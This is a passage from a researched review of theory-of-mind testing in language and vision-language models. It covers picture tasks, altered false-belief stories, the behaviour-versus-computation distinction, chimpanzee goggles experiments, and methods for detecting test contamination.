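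The researchers used regression to compare each model's ratings with the average ratings of 90 people. Roughly, a coefficient near 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means one tends to rise as the other falls. R² is the share of the variation that the relationship accounts for. The models' coefficients ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for the terrains and from −0.02 to 0.39 for the packages, where Claude 3 had the highest coefficient and R² was never above 0.11. Some of the small models gave the same rating every time.

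The supplement to *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* gives two examples of a weak relationship. In one picture, the astronaut ignores the left-hand package and crosses difficult ground to collect the right-hand one. GPT-4V rated the left package 2 and the right one 7, which fits the astronaut's choice. In another, the astronaut collects the left-hand package, but GPT-4V gave the same ratings.

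The second task has 24 pictures of a grid with walls, boxes and two agents. The red agent is trying to reach a star within ten steps. The blue agent can push and pull the boxes, and wants to help or hinder red. The model rates blue's intention from 0 (definitely hinder) to 100 (definitely help). It then rates how much it agrees that red would have reached the star without blue.

People agreed closely about blue's intention, with a coefficient of 0.93 and an R² of 0.86. Otter was the best model, at 0.19 and 0.04. Claude 3's coefficient was −0.25, so its answers leaned slightly towards "hinder" where people saw help. When asked what would have happened without blue, people had a coefficient of 0.83, Claude 3 0.17 and GPT-4V 0.15. Otter dropped to −0.40, which suggests that its first place on the intention question meant very little.

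These results are dismal, but the models also had trouble identifying what was in the pictures. Each grid contains one, two or three boxes, and even GPT-4V and Claude 3 often miscounted them, although they always identified the white background correctly. LLaMA-Adapter V2 answered "two" every time. A model that can't count the boxes can't reliably judge what the blue agent is doing with them, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues accept that poor basic vision explains part of the failure. It may not explain all of it, because GPT-4V counted the care packages better than the other models did, yet its ratings of the astronauts were still only weakly related to people's. This isn't decisive, since counting packages is easier than following a route.

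The models also received only still images, so a single picture had to convey a whole sequence of moves. The researchers expected more realistic pictures of people to suit the models better. The wording of the prompts also affected the results. Asking GPT-4V to reason step by step improved its agreement with people about the packages but made its agreement about the terrains negative. In a separate task about colliding balls, removing the quotation marks around the letters A and B switched some of Fuyu's ratings from one end of the scale to the other, while the two larger models' ratings were much more stable.

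This is weaker evidence for pattern matching than the altered stories. Ullman and Shapira showed models solving a puzzle and then failing when a detail changed, which suggests how they had solved the original. Here the models never succeeded, and they may just have failed to make out the boxes.

### Newer models

All the models discussed so far in this section are now old, and their failures don't show that newer models would also fail. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), which tests whether models can plan and act to produce beliefs in others, GPT-5 did about 25 percentage points better than people on the false-belief tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, did about 55 points worse than people. The early results are still influential, however. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Ullman's alterations, along with the likelihood that models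 saw the tests in training, as grounds for suspecting memorisation.

Part of the improvement extends to pictures. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. People who know where an object really is tend to let that knowledge affect their answer. GPT-5 showed no such effect and assigned a probability of almost 100% to the container that fitted the character's belief, while GPT-4o's answers varied considerably between conditions. GPT-5 responded similarly when the researchers presented the task as an image.

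Those are standard false-belief tasks, but the sceptics' complaint was about altered ones. The best recent evidence on altered tasks comes from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026). De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for each of Ullman's changes, because models might have seen the published ones. They put 14 questions to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reason at length before answering.

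The models did well on ten of the questions, most of them about misleading labels. Claude got full marks, and the others got between 8.5 and 9 out of 10. Claude got 7 with its reasoning switched off. The other four questions were about a moved object in a transparent container, or on top of a container instead of inside it, the same two changes on which GPT-4 had scored 0% in 2023. Every model scored zero on all four, apart from GPT-5, which earned half marks on two.

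In one of the four questions, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's summary of its reasoning called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Claude had recognised the type of puzzle and given its usual answer, although the flower was in plain view. De Haan and colleagues are more lenient, because they think a reader has to picture the room to notice that the flower is visible, which is hard for models that work only with words. They think models had much of the necessary skill all along and that reasoning has made them use it more reliably. Their sample is tiny, and they did not test people, who might also have got these questions wrong.

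They also report earlier benchmark results that are harder to explain away. On reworded Sally-Anne stories, OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting, but only 28.5% when the character's belief was true. o1-preview scored 100% and 36%. We would expect this pattern from a model that assumes characters are mistaken. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek R1 (77% and 59.5%) and reversed for GPT-4o (38.5% and 80.5%).

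So the case for pattern matching is now weaker on several of Ullman's alterations, but two still support it. Ullman anticipated that a future model might pass all of them, and argued that this would not settle the matter. Kosinski had argued that either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or psychologists should stop trusting the tests. Ullman replies that a test can be valid for children and not for machines, because people judge a mind partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. For example, it isn't rude to ignore a recording that wishes visitors a nice day if a motion detector triggers it. Children have also had far less input than language models, and there are independent reasons to think the two are built differently.

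This position is reasonable, but if failures count heavily against a model and successes count for little, no test score could show that the sceptics are wrong. They would need to say what kind of process would satisfy them and how to find out whether a model has it.

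## The case that the question must first be divided

Ullman has since partly described what kind of process would count. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that much of the disagreement comes from the word "have". Researchers who say that a model has theory of mind may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily settle the others.

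They use some simple notation. An onlooker sees someone's actions, A, and attributes mental states, M, to that person. With the woman and her purse, A is the searching, and M is her wish for the phone together with her belief about where it is. Some mental process, f, takes the onlooker from one to the other:

f: A → M

A model that receives the same actions produces its own answer, M′, by its own process, f′. The weakest claim, behaviour matching, is that the model gives the same answer as people (M′ = M). The stronger claim, computation matching, is that it uses the same process (f′ = f). The strongest claim adds that people have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and run it backwards from an action to its likely causes, as in inverse planning. Computation matching implies behaviour matching, but a model could also reach people's answers by a different process.

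Nobody has established what f is. Hu and colleagues mention two rivals to the theory account. People may imagine themselves in the other person's place and see what they would decide, or they may go straight from visible features to a mental state. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, adds the view that the brain has a specialised module for the job, and complains that machine theory of mind still has no agreed formal definition. This uncertainty matters for the pictures of eyes because, if people go straight from a face's features to "frightened", a model that has learned to match the look of the eyes to a word may be doing much the same thing.

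Hu and colleagues use an imaginary robot to show why matching answers may not be enough. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who reaches for their own forehead rather than the reflection seems to recognise themselves. An engineer programs a robot to move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, and the engineer concludes that either the robot recognises itself or the test is no good for children. Neither conclusion follows. Kosinski's choice between crediting models with theory of mind and giving up the psychologists' tests fails for the same reason. But we know that the robot doesn't recognise itself only because we know its program. Nobody wrote a rule like that into a language model, so the example shows that a test can mislead, but not whether these tests do.

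The division also helps sort the findings. Most positive results show models giving the same answers as people. Researchers designed most negative ones, including Ullman's altered stories, to show that models reach those answers by some other process. Hu and colleagues point out that both can be true.

The sorting is less clear-cut than it sounds, because a wrong answer about a transparent bag is also behaviour. The altered stories test that behaviour over a wider range. Two identical processes should give the same answers everywhere, so a clear difference on one kind of story counts against f′ = f. Agreement on familiar stories counts for much less, since many processes would produce it. Agreement over a very wide range can rule some of them out. A table of every product of two numbers with up to twenty digits would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, so a machine that reliably got such products right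 could not be looking them up. We still couldn't tell from its answers which method of multiplication it used.

Hu and colleagues therefore favour tests that change the situation but keep the underlying principle the same. In AGENT, a benchmark they recommend, a model may learn from scenes in which an agent crosses a bridge to avoid walking round a pit. It is then tested on scenes in which the easy way is through a hole in a barrier.

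### How a score can mislead

Even researchers who agree on a definition may not be measuring what they defined. Hu and colleagues worry that companies train their models on published failures, a practice they call "training away". They imagine a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table, and that adds the correct answer to the table whenever someone finds a mistake. Its score keeps rising, but it still only looks up answers. New questions help only for a while, because a company can also train on whatever researchers send to its model during a test. Hu and colleagues propose using models that anyone can download and that don't change afterwards.

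They give no documented case of a company doing this to a theory-of-mind test, and the later evidence is mixed. Newer models do far better on Ullman's misleading labels, which could mean that developers trained on them or that the models improved. But the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested still did badly on objects moved between transparent containers, about three years after Ullman published that change. If developers trained on his examples, the models did not learn the general point from them.

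Altered stories can also make a model look worse than it is. To follow the transparent-bag story, a reader has to keep track of Sam's beliefs, know what transparency is, and connect it with what she can see. Someone who didn't know the word "transparent" might get the answer wrong, and we wouldn't conclude that they cannot attribute beliefs. Hu and colleagues call such extra requirements auxiliary demands. Developmental psychologists have the same problem, since some children who fail a standard task show signs of understanding on a version with fewer of these demands. As models improve, testers need more complicated items to find their errors, and the auxiliary demands are likely to grow.

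Wording can add to the difficulty. In one of the altered stories Shapira and colleagues used, a hard drive holds audio files, yet "confusingly" its label reads "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The right answer is that she believes her boss, but the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody is about to be confused. Someone watching the scene would have no such cue. Pictures and video remove this problem but add other demands, such as counting the boxes in a grid.

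Hu and colleagues ask testers to list the auxiliary demands of each task, add control conditions for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. These steps seem sensible whichever definition one prefers.

### The same dispute about apes

Animal psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Heyes (1998) reviewed the evidence in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* and found none of it convincing, because in every case the animals could have succeeded by chance, by learned association or by reasoning about what they could observe.

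Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello then ran some of the best-known experiments on the question. They placed a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of a room and hid food between them. The low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go for the food if the dominant one had not seen it being hidden. A natural interpretation is that the low-ranking chimpanzee understood what its rival knew.

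Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, object that a chimpanzee could do just as well by following a behavioural rule to leave food alone if a dominant animal was facing it when it was put there. The experimenters had a control in which one dominant animal (Joe) watched the food being hidden and another (Mary) competed for it. The low-ranking animal was bolder with Mary, but a chimpanzee could manage that by noting that Joe was present when the food was hidden and Mary was not.

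Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour and use them to predict what comes next, so their objection does not depend on chimpanzees learning each response by rote. An animal can't see another's mind, so to infer that a rival has seen the food, it must first notice that the rival was there and facing the right way. That observation is enough to predict what the rival will do, so a belief about the rival's mind adds nothing. Any further control built on familiar behaviour has the same flaw, so "control will chase control with no end in sight".

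This also bears on the argument that theory of mind is the simplest explanation of a model's success on many different tests. Heyes considered the same argument about apes and rejected it. Many successes support theory of mind only if it explains each of them better than rival explanations do. If each test has its own simple alternative explanation, running more tests of the same sort doesn't help much.

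Heyes proposed a solution, later known as the goggles experiment. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for rim colour. It can see through one pair but not the other. Before the test, it never watches anyone else wear them. Separately, it learns to take advice about hidden food from a trainer who watched the hiding and to ignore one who had left the room. In the test, both trainers stay, each wearing a different pair of goggles, while someone hides the food. If the chimpanzee follows the trainer in the see-through pair, it has only the rim colour to go on, and it knows what that colour means only from wearing the goggles itself. Povinelli and Vonk endorsed a version with red and blue buckets, and insisted that the cue be arbitrary and that the animal have no chance to learn how others behave with it.

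The results so far are modest. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) gave 25 chimpanzees experience of a face mask that was either opaque or see-through, then had an experimenter put on the mask and turn towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked where she was facing in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. In a similar study, 18-month-old infants did take their own experience into account.

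Karg and colleagues then set up a competition in which eighteen chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while an experimenter sat opposite, ready to pull it away if she saw a hand. Both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the animal had earlier seen through one of them from another angle. The chimpanzees chose the box that hid their hand about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%, and showed no preference when the experimenter had left the room. The effect was statistically significant but small. They did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent, although that should have been easier.

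In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the idea with a false-belief task. They let about half of 47 apes discover that a cloth barrier was see-through from close up, and the rest that it was opaque. Each ape then watched the same video, in which a man sees an object go into one of two boxes and hides behind such a barrier. While he is there, someone moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box, while the others showed no preference. However, only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, and there was no difference in where they looked first. The method also has a poor record with young children, as the failed replication by Kampis and colleagues showed, although Kano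 and colleagues did reproduce their own earlier result in apes.

The experiment excludes the simple rule that people search where they last saw a thing, since both groups watched the same man do the same things. But Kano and colleagues accept that a more elaborate rule could still explain the results. The apes may have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then expected the man to search where he last had a clear view of the object. The philosopher Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, had argued that Povinelli and Vonk's proposed test is open to their own criticism. Instead of asking animals to predict behaviour, she would give them the chance to look for explanations when someone behaves strangely. By 2020 Povinelli himself had written that his earlier optimism about settling such questions by experiment needed "considerable dampening".

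Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, reported that bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often when the experimenter had not seen where it went. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replied that the animals had learned during practice that someone who watched the hiding would hand over the food anyway. They may therefore have pointed less in those trials because they didn't need to. Tauzin proposes testing only in situations that are new to the animal, which is also the standard remedy for contamination.

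Whether any behavioural test can meet Povinelli's objection depends on how general the objection is. If a critic may invent a new rule after each experiment, no test can meet the objection, because some rule will always fit the results so far. If the critic has to state the rule beforehand, a good experiment can refute that rule, as the goggles tests have begun to do. The surviving rules also become harder to tell apart from mind-reading. An animal that learns from its own experience what can be seen through, and applies this to others in new situations, has much of what we mean by a concept of seeing. If the rule and the concept led to the same predictions in every case, they would differ only in what happens inside the animal's head.

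Language models make the behavioural side of this harder. A researcher could show a vision-language model the view through a red barrier and a blue one, then ask what a person behind each can see. But the goggles experiment depends on the subject having no chance to learn how others behave in such a situation, and a language model has read about many people in blindfolds and behind closed curtains. Once it knew that the red barrier blocks the view, it could work out the answer from those descriptions.

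### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who muddles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), applies this distinction to machines and asks when an unhumanlike mistake reflects a deep difference from people and when only a superficial one.

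Defenders of models can use the distinction to explain failures. GPT-4 did badly at detecting a faux pas, apparently because it gave overly cautious, noncommittal answers. We often make this kind of allowance for people. Nobody doubted, for example, that the volunteers who made mistakes on the stories in *CoMMET* had theory of mind. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of what people can do "anthropofabulation".

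Sceptics can apply the same distinction to successes. When a person does something clever, we assume they can also do related things. The blog post *Performance and Competence* describes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that we have no right to assume this of a machine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, similarly warns that passing a test designed for people does not establish a robust, general ability in a model.

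This distinction risks letting defenders of the models excuse every failure and critics dismiss every success. A defender who blames a failure on performance should have to name the obstacle and show that the model answers correctly once it is removed, without being given the answer. Pi and colleagues' experiment shows the difficulty, because the hint that helped GPT-4 gave away most of what it had failed to infer. Letting a model enlarge part of a picture is fairer help, because the model still has to work out what the people in it want or believe.

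### Whether the division settles anything

The division explains how a model can match people on a standard test without thinking as they do, but it doesn't settle whether models infer mental states. Hu and colleagues think evaluation should be about computation but leave open which computation people use, so a researcher who accepts their advice still doesn't know which one to test for.

Someone who thinks that models do infer mental states might say that this uses the wrong standard, because a calculator really does multiply, though not the way a child does. This seems to me the best reply on that side, and it exposes a gap in the three claims. A model might represent people's beliefs and desires and reason from them, but by a process quite unlike ours. Under Hu and colleagues' scheme it would count only as matching behaviour, as would a machine that looks up its answers in a table, although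 most people would want to separate the two.

A sceptic would probably welcome the emphasis on computation but deny that models match people's behaviour, citing how models answer when an object is in plain view. That reply is fair, but the sceptic must then compare models with real people on the same altered items and show that the gap comes from reasoning about minds, not from transparency, visual perception or wording.

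*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) avoids part of the problem by separating causal theory of mind, which means understanding mental states as causes of behaviour, from associative theory of mind, which means predicting behaviour from cues that usually go with a mental state. This distinction doesn't require a model to think like a person. Researchers can also test it, because someone who understands that a belief causes an action can work out how to change the action by changing the belief. A complex enough set of associations might still imitate this, so Povinelli's objection remains.

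Researchers can examine a model's internal activity and control what it learns from, which they cannot do with apes. Hu and colleagues suggest, for example, training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe" to find out whether those words matter for theory of mind. They also warn that researchers who look inside a model must still decide what would count as a representation of a belief before claiming to have found one.

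## Whether the model has seen the test before

Most companies keep the training data of their leading models secret. When one of these models does well on a social test, outside researchers can't look up whether the questions were in its training data. This doubt applies mainly to successes, since a model that gets the answers wrong has evidently not memorised them, but the claim that models infer mental states depends on those successes.

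### Four kinds of exposure

In the three-panel picture, a man moves a woman's cup while she is out of the kitchen. If a model correctly answers that she thinks the cup is above the sink, its training data may have included the picture and the question with the answer, or the picture or the question without the answer. The data may have included a paraphrase, such as a written story about a mug that someone moves from one cabinet to another. Or it may have included only hundreds of less similar stories in which somebody misses an event and is then mistaken, so that the model was trained on the general form of the task.

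| What the model saw in training | Claim this undermines | Claim that can still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item with its answer | The model worked out the answer | The model can solve other items |
| The item without its answer | The scene was new to the model | The model worked out the answer |
| A paraphrase with its answer | New wording kept the model from recalling the answer | The model can solve items with a different story |
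| The general form of the task | Success on such items shows a general grasp of beliefs | The model can solve new items of this type |

Seeing a test picture in training may help a model even without the test's answer, because pictures on the web often come with captions, and a caption can state what someone in the picture wants or feels. Guo and colleagues wrote new questions for pictures from public collections, so their test does not rule this out.

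Paraphrases of test questions are hard to remove from training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that even after a developer deletes the exact questions, reworded versions, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and similar synthetic data can remain. Forty years of writing about the Sally-Anne test must contain a lot of such material.

Seeing test items during training doesn't always help a model, though. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test items to the training data. The models memorised and used the items, but long enough training on other material could weaken or reverse the effect. However, *FictionalQA* (2025) cites evidence that fairly small leaks, verbatim or reworded, can raise scores. A researcher who finds a test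 item in the training data therefore still has to show that it changed the model's answers.

### Looking for traces in text

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the developers broke each test item into overlapping eight-word sequences, indexed them, and checked every training document for a match. They deleted the matching documents, which made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of their data.

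The developers acknowledge that this search can't find paraphrased or translated items. They searched for 208 tests but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report, so a psychologist who used another test on these models could not assume that it had been filtered out.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of the problems in another. When they ran the usual filters on these duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data, yet one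 part of it still contained at least 49.5% of a logic test word for word. (They have since corrected this.)

When the training data are secret, researchers look for traces in the model's behaviour. One method relies on the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The researcher feeds in the test item, notes the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

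average log-likelihood = [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word n)] / n

A value closer to zero means the text was more predictable to the model. If a test item is much more predictable than similar text that the model can't have seen, the item may have been in the training data.

But text can be predictable for other reasons. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined several language tests, including ANLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage. For the largest Olmo 3 model, two parts of ANLI had likelihood scores of −1.07 and −1.03, while the other tests scored between −1.49 and −2.25. The passages in those two parts come from Wikipedia, and a search of Olmo's public training data found many of them but very few of the test items. Training on the source text had therefore produced scores that look like contamination, even though the model had rarely seen the test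 itself. A new story about a marble and a basket might also look suspiciously predictable, because so many older stories resemble it.

Researchers can also hide a word or one of the wrong answer options and ask the model to restore it. Hiding a wrong option works well when the test-writer could have picked many others, because the model can't work out which one they chose by reasoning about the question. The method is poorly suited to false-belief stories, where the wrong option is usually the only other container.

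The blanked word can also be too easy to guess. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, models restored 43–70% of the blanked words in tests made of sentence pairs, but 23–35% when the researchers blanked out only words that appeared nowhere else in the item. Much of the apparent memory was probably copying from the other sentence.

### Why these methods mislead when there are pictures

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a picture test can leak into a model's training data. The question may appear in the text that the language model learned from before it was given images (unimodal contamination), or the picture and question may appear together in the later visual training data (cross-modal contamination). A developer who checks only the visual training data will miss the first kind.

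They tried three text-based detectors on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open vision-language model, and the detectors went wrong in different ways.

Song and colleagues measured likelihood as perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of every word and rises with its uncertainty. Perplexity was between 1.44 and 1.82 on all four tests they tried, including a recent one that was less likely to have leaked, so a low value does little to identify a contaminated test. They attribute this to the model's training to follow instructions, which makes differences in likelihood less pronounced.

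Next they blanked out words in captions. LLaVA restored exactly 24% of the missing words in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and 22% in NoCaps, a similar collection. But the model could also see the photographs, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that it had memorised the caption. If the missing word was "bike", for example, the model might have seen a bike in the picture.

The last detector compares a model's outputs with the test data. It reported 0% contamination on both collections, although the sources of LLaVA's training data may well have overlapped with them. Song and colleagues think the outputs differed too much from the original wording for the comparison to work. So this detector could miss real contamination, in addition to the false positives possible with the blanked words.

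### Comparing the original with a changed version

Song and colleagues instead propose changing test items in ways that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the score falls. They shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer moves. They translate captions into Chinese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. They then blank out a noun, verb or adjective in both the original and the reworded caption, and ask the model to restore it with the picture in view. The picture should help about equally with both versions, so any difference in performance should come from familiarity with the original words.

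They calculate two numbers:

Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

Φ = number of items right before and wrong after / number of all items

A clearly negative Δ suggests that much of the test has leaked. Φ is meant to detect leaks of single items that would not show up in the average.

To check whether this works, they retrained a smaller LLaVA model with test items added to its training data. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the clean model scored about 61% whether or not they shuffled the options. The contaminated models scored 69–72% with the original order and lost 2 to 3 points after shuffling. On NoCaps, the clean model lost 0.9 points, while the contaminated models lost 3.4 to 6.1.

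The method detected the contamination but underestimated its effect on ScienceQA. Contamination had raised scores by 9.0 points on average, and 5.9 of those points remained after shuffling the answer options, so the models had evidently learned more than the position of the right answer. For captions, rewording removed most of the unfair gain, leaving 1.1 of 5.2 points.

Song and colleagues also tested twelve existing models, all now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.3 points on the ScienceQA training questions and 2.4 on the test questions, but nothing on MMStar, a newer test. GPT-4o showed no loss on any of the three. The caption results are harder to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 5.3 points on a collection of captioned artworks included because it was recent. The collection may have leaked anyway, or translating the captions into Chinese and back may have made some of them harder to complete.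 The procedure also blanks out a randomly chosen word in each version, so the two missing words may be different.

Song and colleagues concede that a leak may go unnoticed if the model generalises well enough from the leaked item to answer the changed one. The shuffling test would also fail if developers shuffled answer options during training.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, found similar weaknesses when they trained two open models on the test items. Rotating the answer options, for example, failed to expose some models that had been trained on the test two or three times. They propose changing the picture so that the right answer changes too. In one example, they replace the speed-limit sign in a photograph of a road. A model that relies on a memorised answer instead of reading the sign will then get the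 question wrong.

| Model | Times trained on the test | Score with original pictures | Score with altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 38% | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 42% | 33% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 | 51% | 37% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 62% | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 99% | 56% |

These differences are much larger than the ones from shuffling. But the clean models did far better on the altered pictures than on the originals, so the altered questions were easier. A lightly contaminated model might also do better on them and so pass the check. Park and colleagues also trained their models on the test alone, which is much heavier exposure than a few web pages among billions. Altering pictures in this way suits social tests, and one example is the version of the cup picture in which the woman watches the move.

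### Asking the model where a picture comes from

A blunter method is to show the model a test item and ask what it is. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GenPT* with the Thematic Apperception Test, a set of ambiguous pictures from the 1930s. People make up stories about the pictures, and psychologists read the stories for signs of the teller's motives and feelings. Wang and colleagues wanted to give such a test to chatbots playing assigned characters and worried that the models would already recognise the pictures.

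They asked three groups of questions. Some were about the source, such as whether the model had seen the picture before and which card it was. Others asked for a story, to see whether it would match the usual interpretation of the card. The rest asked for facts that the picture doesn't show, such as its date and which trait psychologists use it to assess. Google's Gemini identified the picture as card 12F. It described the younger woman and the hooded older woman behind her, and listed themes that people commonly see in them, including ageing and death.

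This is hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the card and to writing about it. But the published evidence covers only one model and one card, and some of the questions name the test, which reveals the picture's source. Gemini's reply also mentions GenPT, the researchers' own project, so it must have had information besides the picture, perhaps from earlier in the conversation. A useful control would be to ask the same questions about a new picture in the same style. If Gemini gave that picture a card number too, the method would be indicating exposure where there had been none.

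Recognising a test is also different from knowing its answers, and the Thematic Apperception Test has no right answers. On that test, a model may seem to be making up a story when it is repeating the textbook interpretation. On tests with right answers, recognition can even hurt performance, as it did with Claude and the story about the flower in plain view. Failure to recognise a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model may have learned from a page without being able to say where the material came from.

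### Two checks on social tests

In *MultivationBench*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) applied the caption method of Song and colleagues to their own test, which asks what motivates characters in stories told through pictures and text. The stories come from three existing collections. Chung and colleagues took 100 items from each and compared the scores of a model they do not name on the original text and on a paraphrase. With the paraphrase, the score fell by 7 points on MovieBench, a collection based on films, and by 3 on a second collection, but rose by 6 on the third. Chung and colleagues rated the risk of contamination as low or very low for all three collections.

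A sample of 100 is too small to support that rating. For MovieBench, Chung and colleagues report a Φ of 22%. If they calculated it as Song and colleagues do, 22 items went from right to wrong. The net loss was 7, so 15 must have gone from wrong to right. If the paraphrases were exactly as hard as the originals, each of these 37 changes would be like the toss of a coin, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur about one time in three. The uncertainty in the difference is:

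standard error = √(22 + 15 − 7²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.06, or 6 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 5. (The Φ for the second collection is 17.5%, which can't be a whole number of items out of 100, so the calculation may have differed somewhat. If fewer items changed, the interval would be narrower.)

This neither establishes that MovieBench leaked nor shows that the risk is low. On Song and colleagues' scale for captions, a fall of 7 points would count as severe. But with this many items changing, the fall would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, which is twice the largest fall that Song and colleagues produced by deliberately training on captions. Chung and colleagues would have needed roughly 600 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 7 points. The rise of 6 points on the third collection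 also suggests that scores can shift this much for reasons other than memorisation, since remembering the original words can't make a paraphrase easier.

The same arithmetic weakens some of Song and colleagues' findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 306 of 2,000 items on the ScienceQA training questions and gained 200, a fall well beyond chance. But Song and colleagues also count GPT-4o's 3.7-point fall on COCO as a sign of leakage. GPT-4o lost 231 of 1,000 items there and gained 194, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 times in 100.

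Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *MuSeToM*, looked for memorised text instead. Their text-only test covers when a character has enough evidence to change a belief. They adapted its stories from two public theory-of-mind tests, BigToM and OpenToM. In one check, they named the source test and asked each model for an example from it with the answer. In the other, they gave the model the first sentence of a story and asked for the next one. They ran each check 100 times for every model and source and found no matches. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual theory-of-mind test, used the same two methods.

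With zero matches in 100 attempts, the model can probably recite fewer than 3% of the stories. If it could continue 3% correctly, a random sample of 100 would contain none of those only about 5% of the time. But a model can benefit from having seen a story without being able to recite it, and neither check would detect a paraphrase. Chan and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination, but they also wrote new evidence and new questions for the old stories. This is a stronger point in their favour, because a model that had memorised the originals would still lack the answers.

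### Whether hard questions and separate answer files are enough

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues ran no such check on the pictures of astronauts and boxes. They argued that the models could not have memorised the solutions, because the problems require higher-level reasoning and the original researchers mostly stored people's answers in separate data files. Someone would have had to match those answers with the pictures before training a model on them, which the team thought extremely unlikely because there are few pictures and the matching takes work.

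Their point about reasoning overlooks that a question may require reasoning from someone who has never seen it but only memory from someone who has. A model that had seen people's average rating for an astronaut picture could repeat the number without considering the route. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, similarly argues that answering its questions takes more than recalling isolated content. It adds that if memorisation were the main cause, scores should rise steadily from older models to newer ones, and they do not. But models also differ in size and ability, which could easily hide such a trend.

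The point about separate files is better, because separate files make it unlikely that the model saw the exact item with its answer, at least by accident. The model could still have seen the pictures alone, the published papers that explain how people judge such scenes, or other puzzles of the same kind.

The original argument has also become weaker with time. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues put all their data in a public repository, along with the code to repeat their analysis, so the pictures, the human answers and the means of matching them are now in one place. Nobody has shown that a developer trained a model on the repository, but a researcher who got good results from a current model on the astronaut pictures could not rely on the original argument.

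Whether the models had seen the test before hardly matters for the original study, because they did badly on the psychology tasks. If they had matched people's ratings, the study would have relied much more on the argument about prior exposure.

### Preventing exposure

Since detection is unreliable, many researchers try to use items that a model can't have seen. The simplest way is to write them after the model's training cutoff. The newer eyes test was good evidence about GPT-4o for this reason. But the protection lasts only until the next model. *RPC-Bench* reserved papers from 2024 for testing, and all of them may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

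Test-makers can keep their questions private and let developers submit models for scoring, or replace the questions regularly, as *FictionalQA* describes. A private test protects against leaks of exact items only while it stays private, and keeping it private can be difficult if researchers have to send the questions to a company's servers. Outsiders also can't check whether a private test's questions are any good, which is a serious drawback for social tests because people can reasonably disagree about what someone in a picture is feeling.

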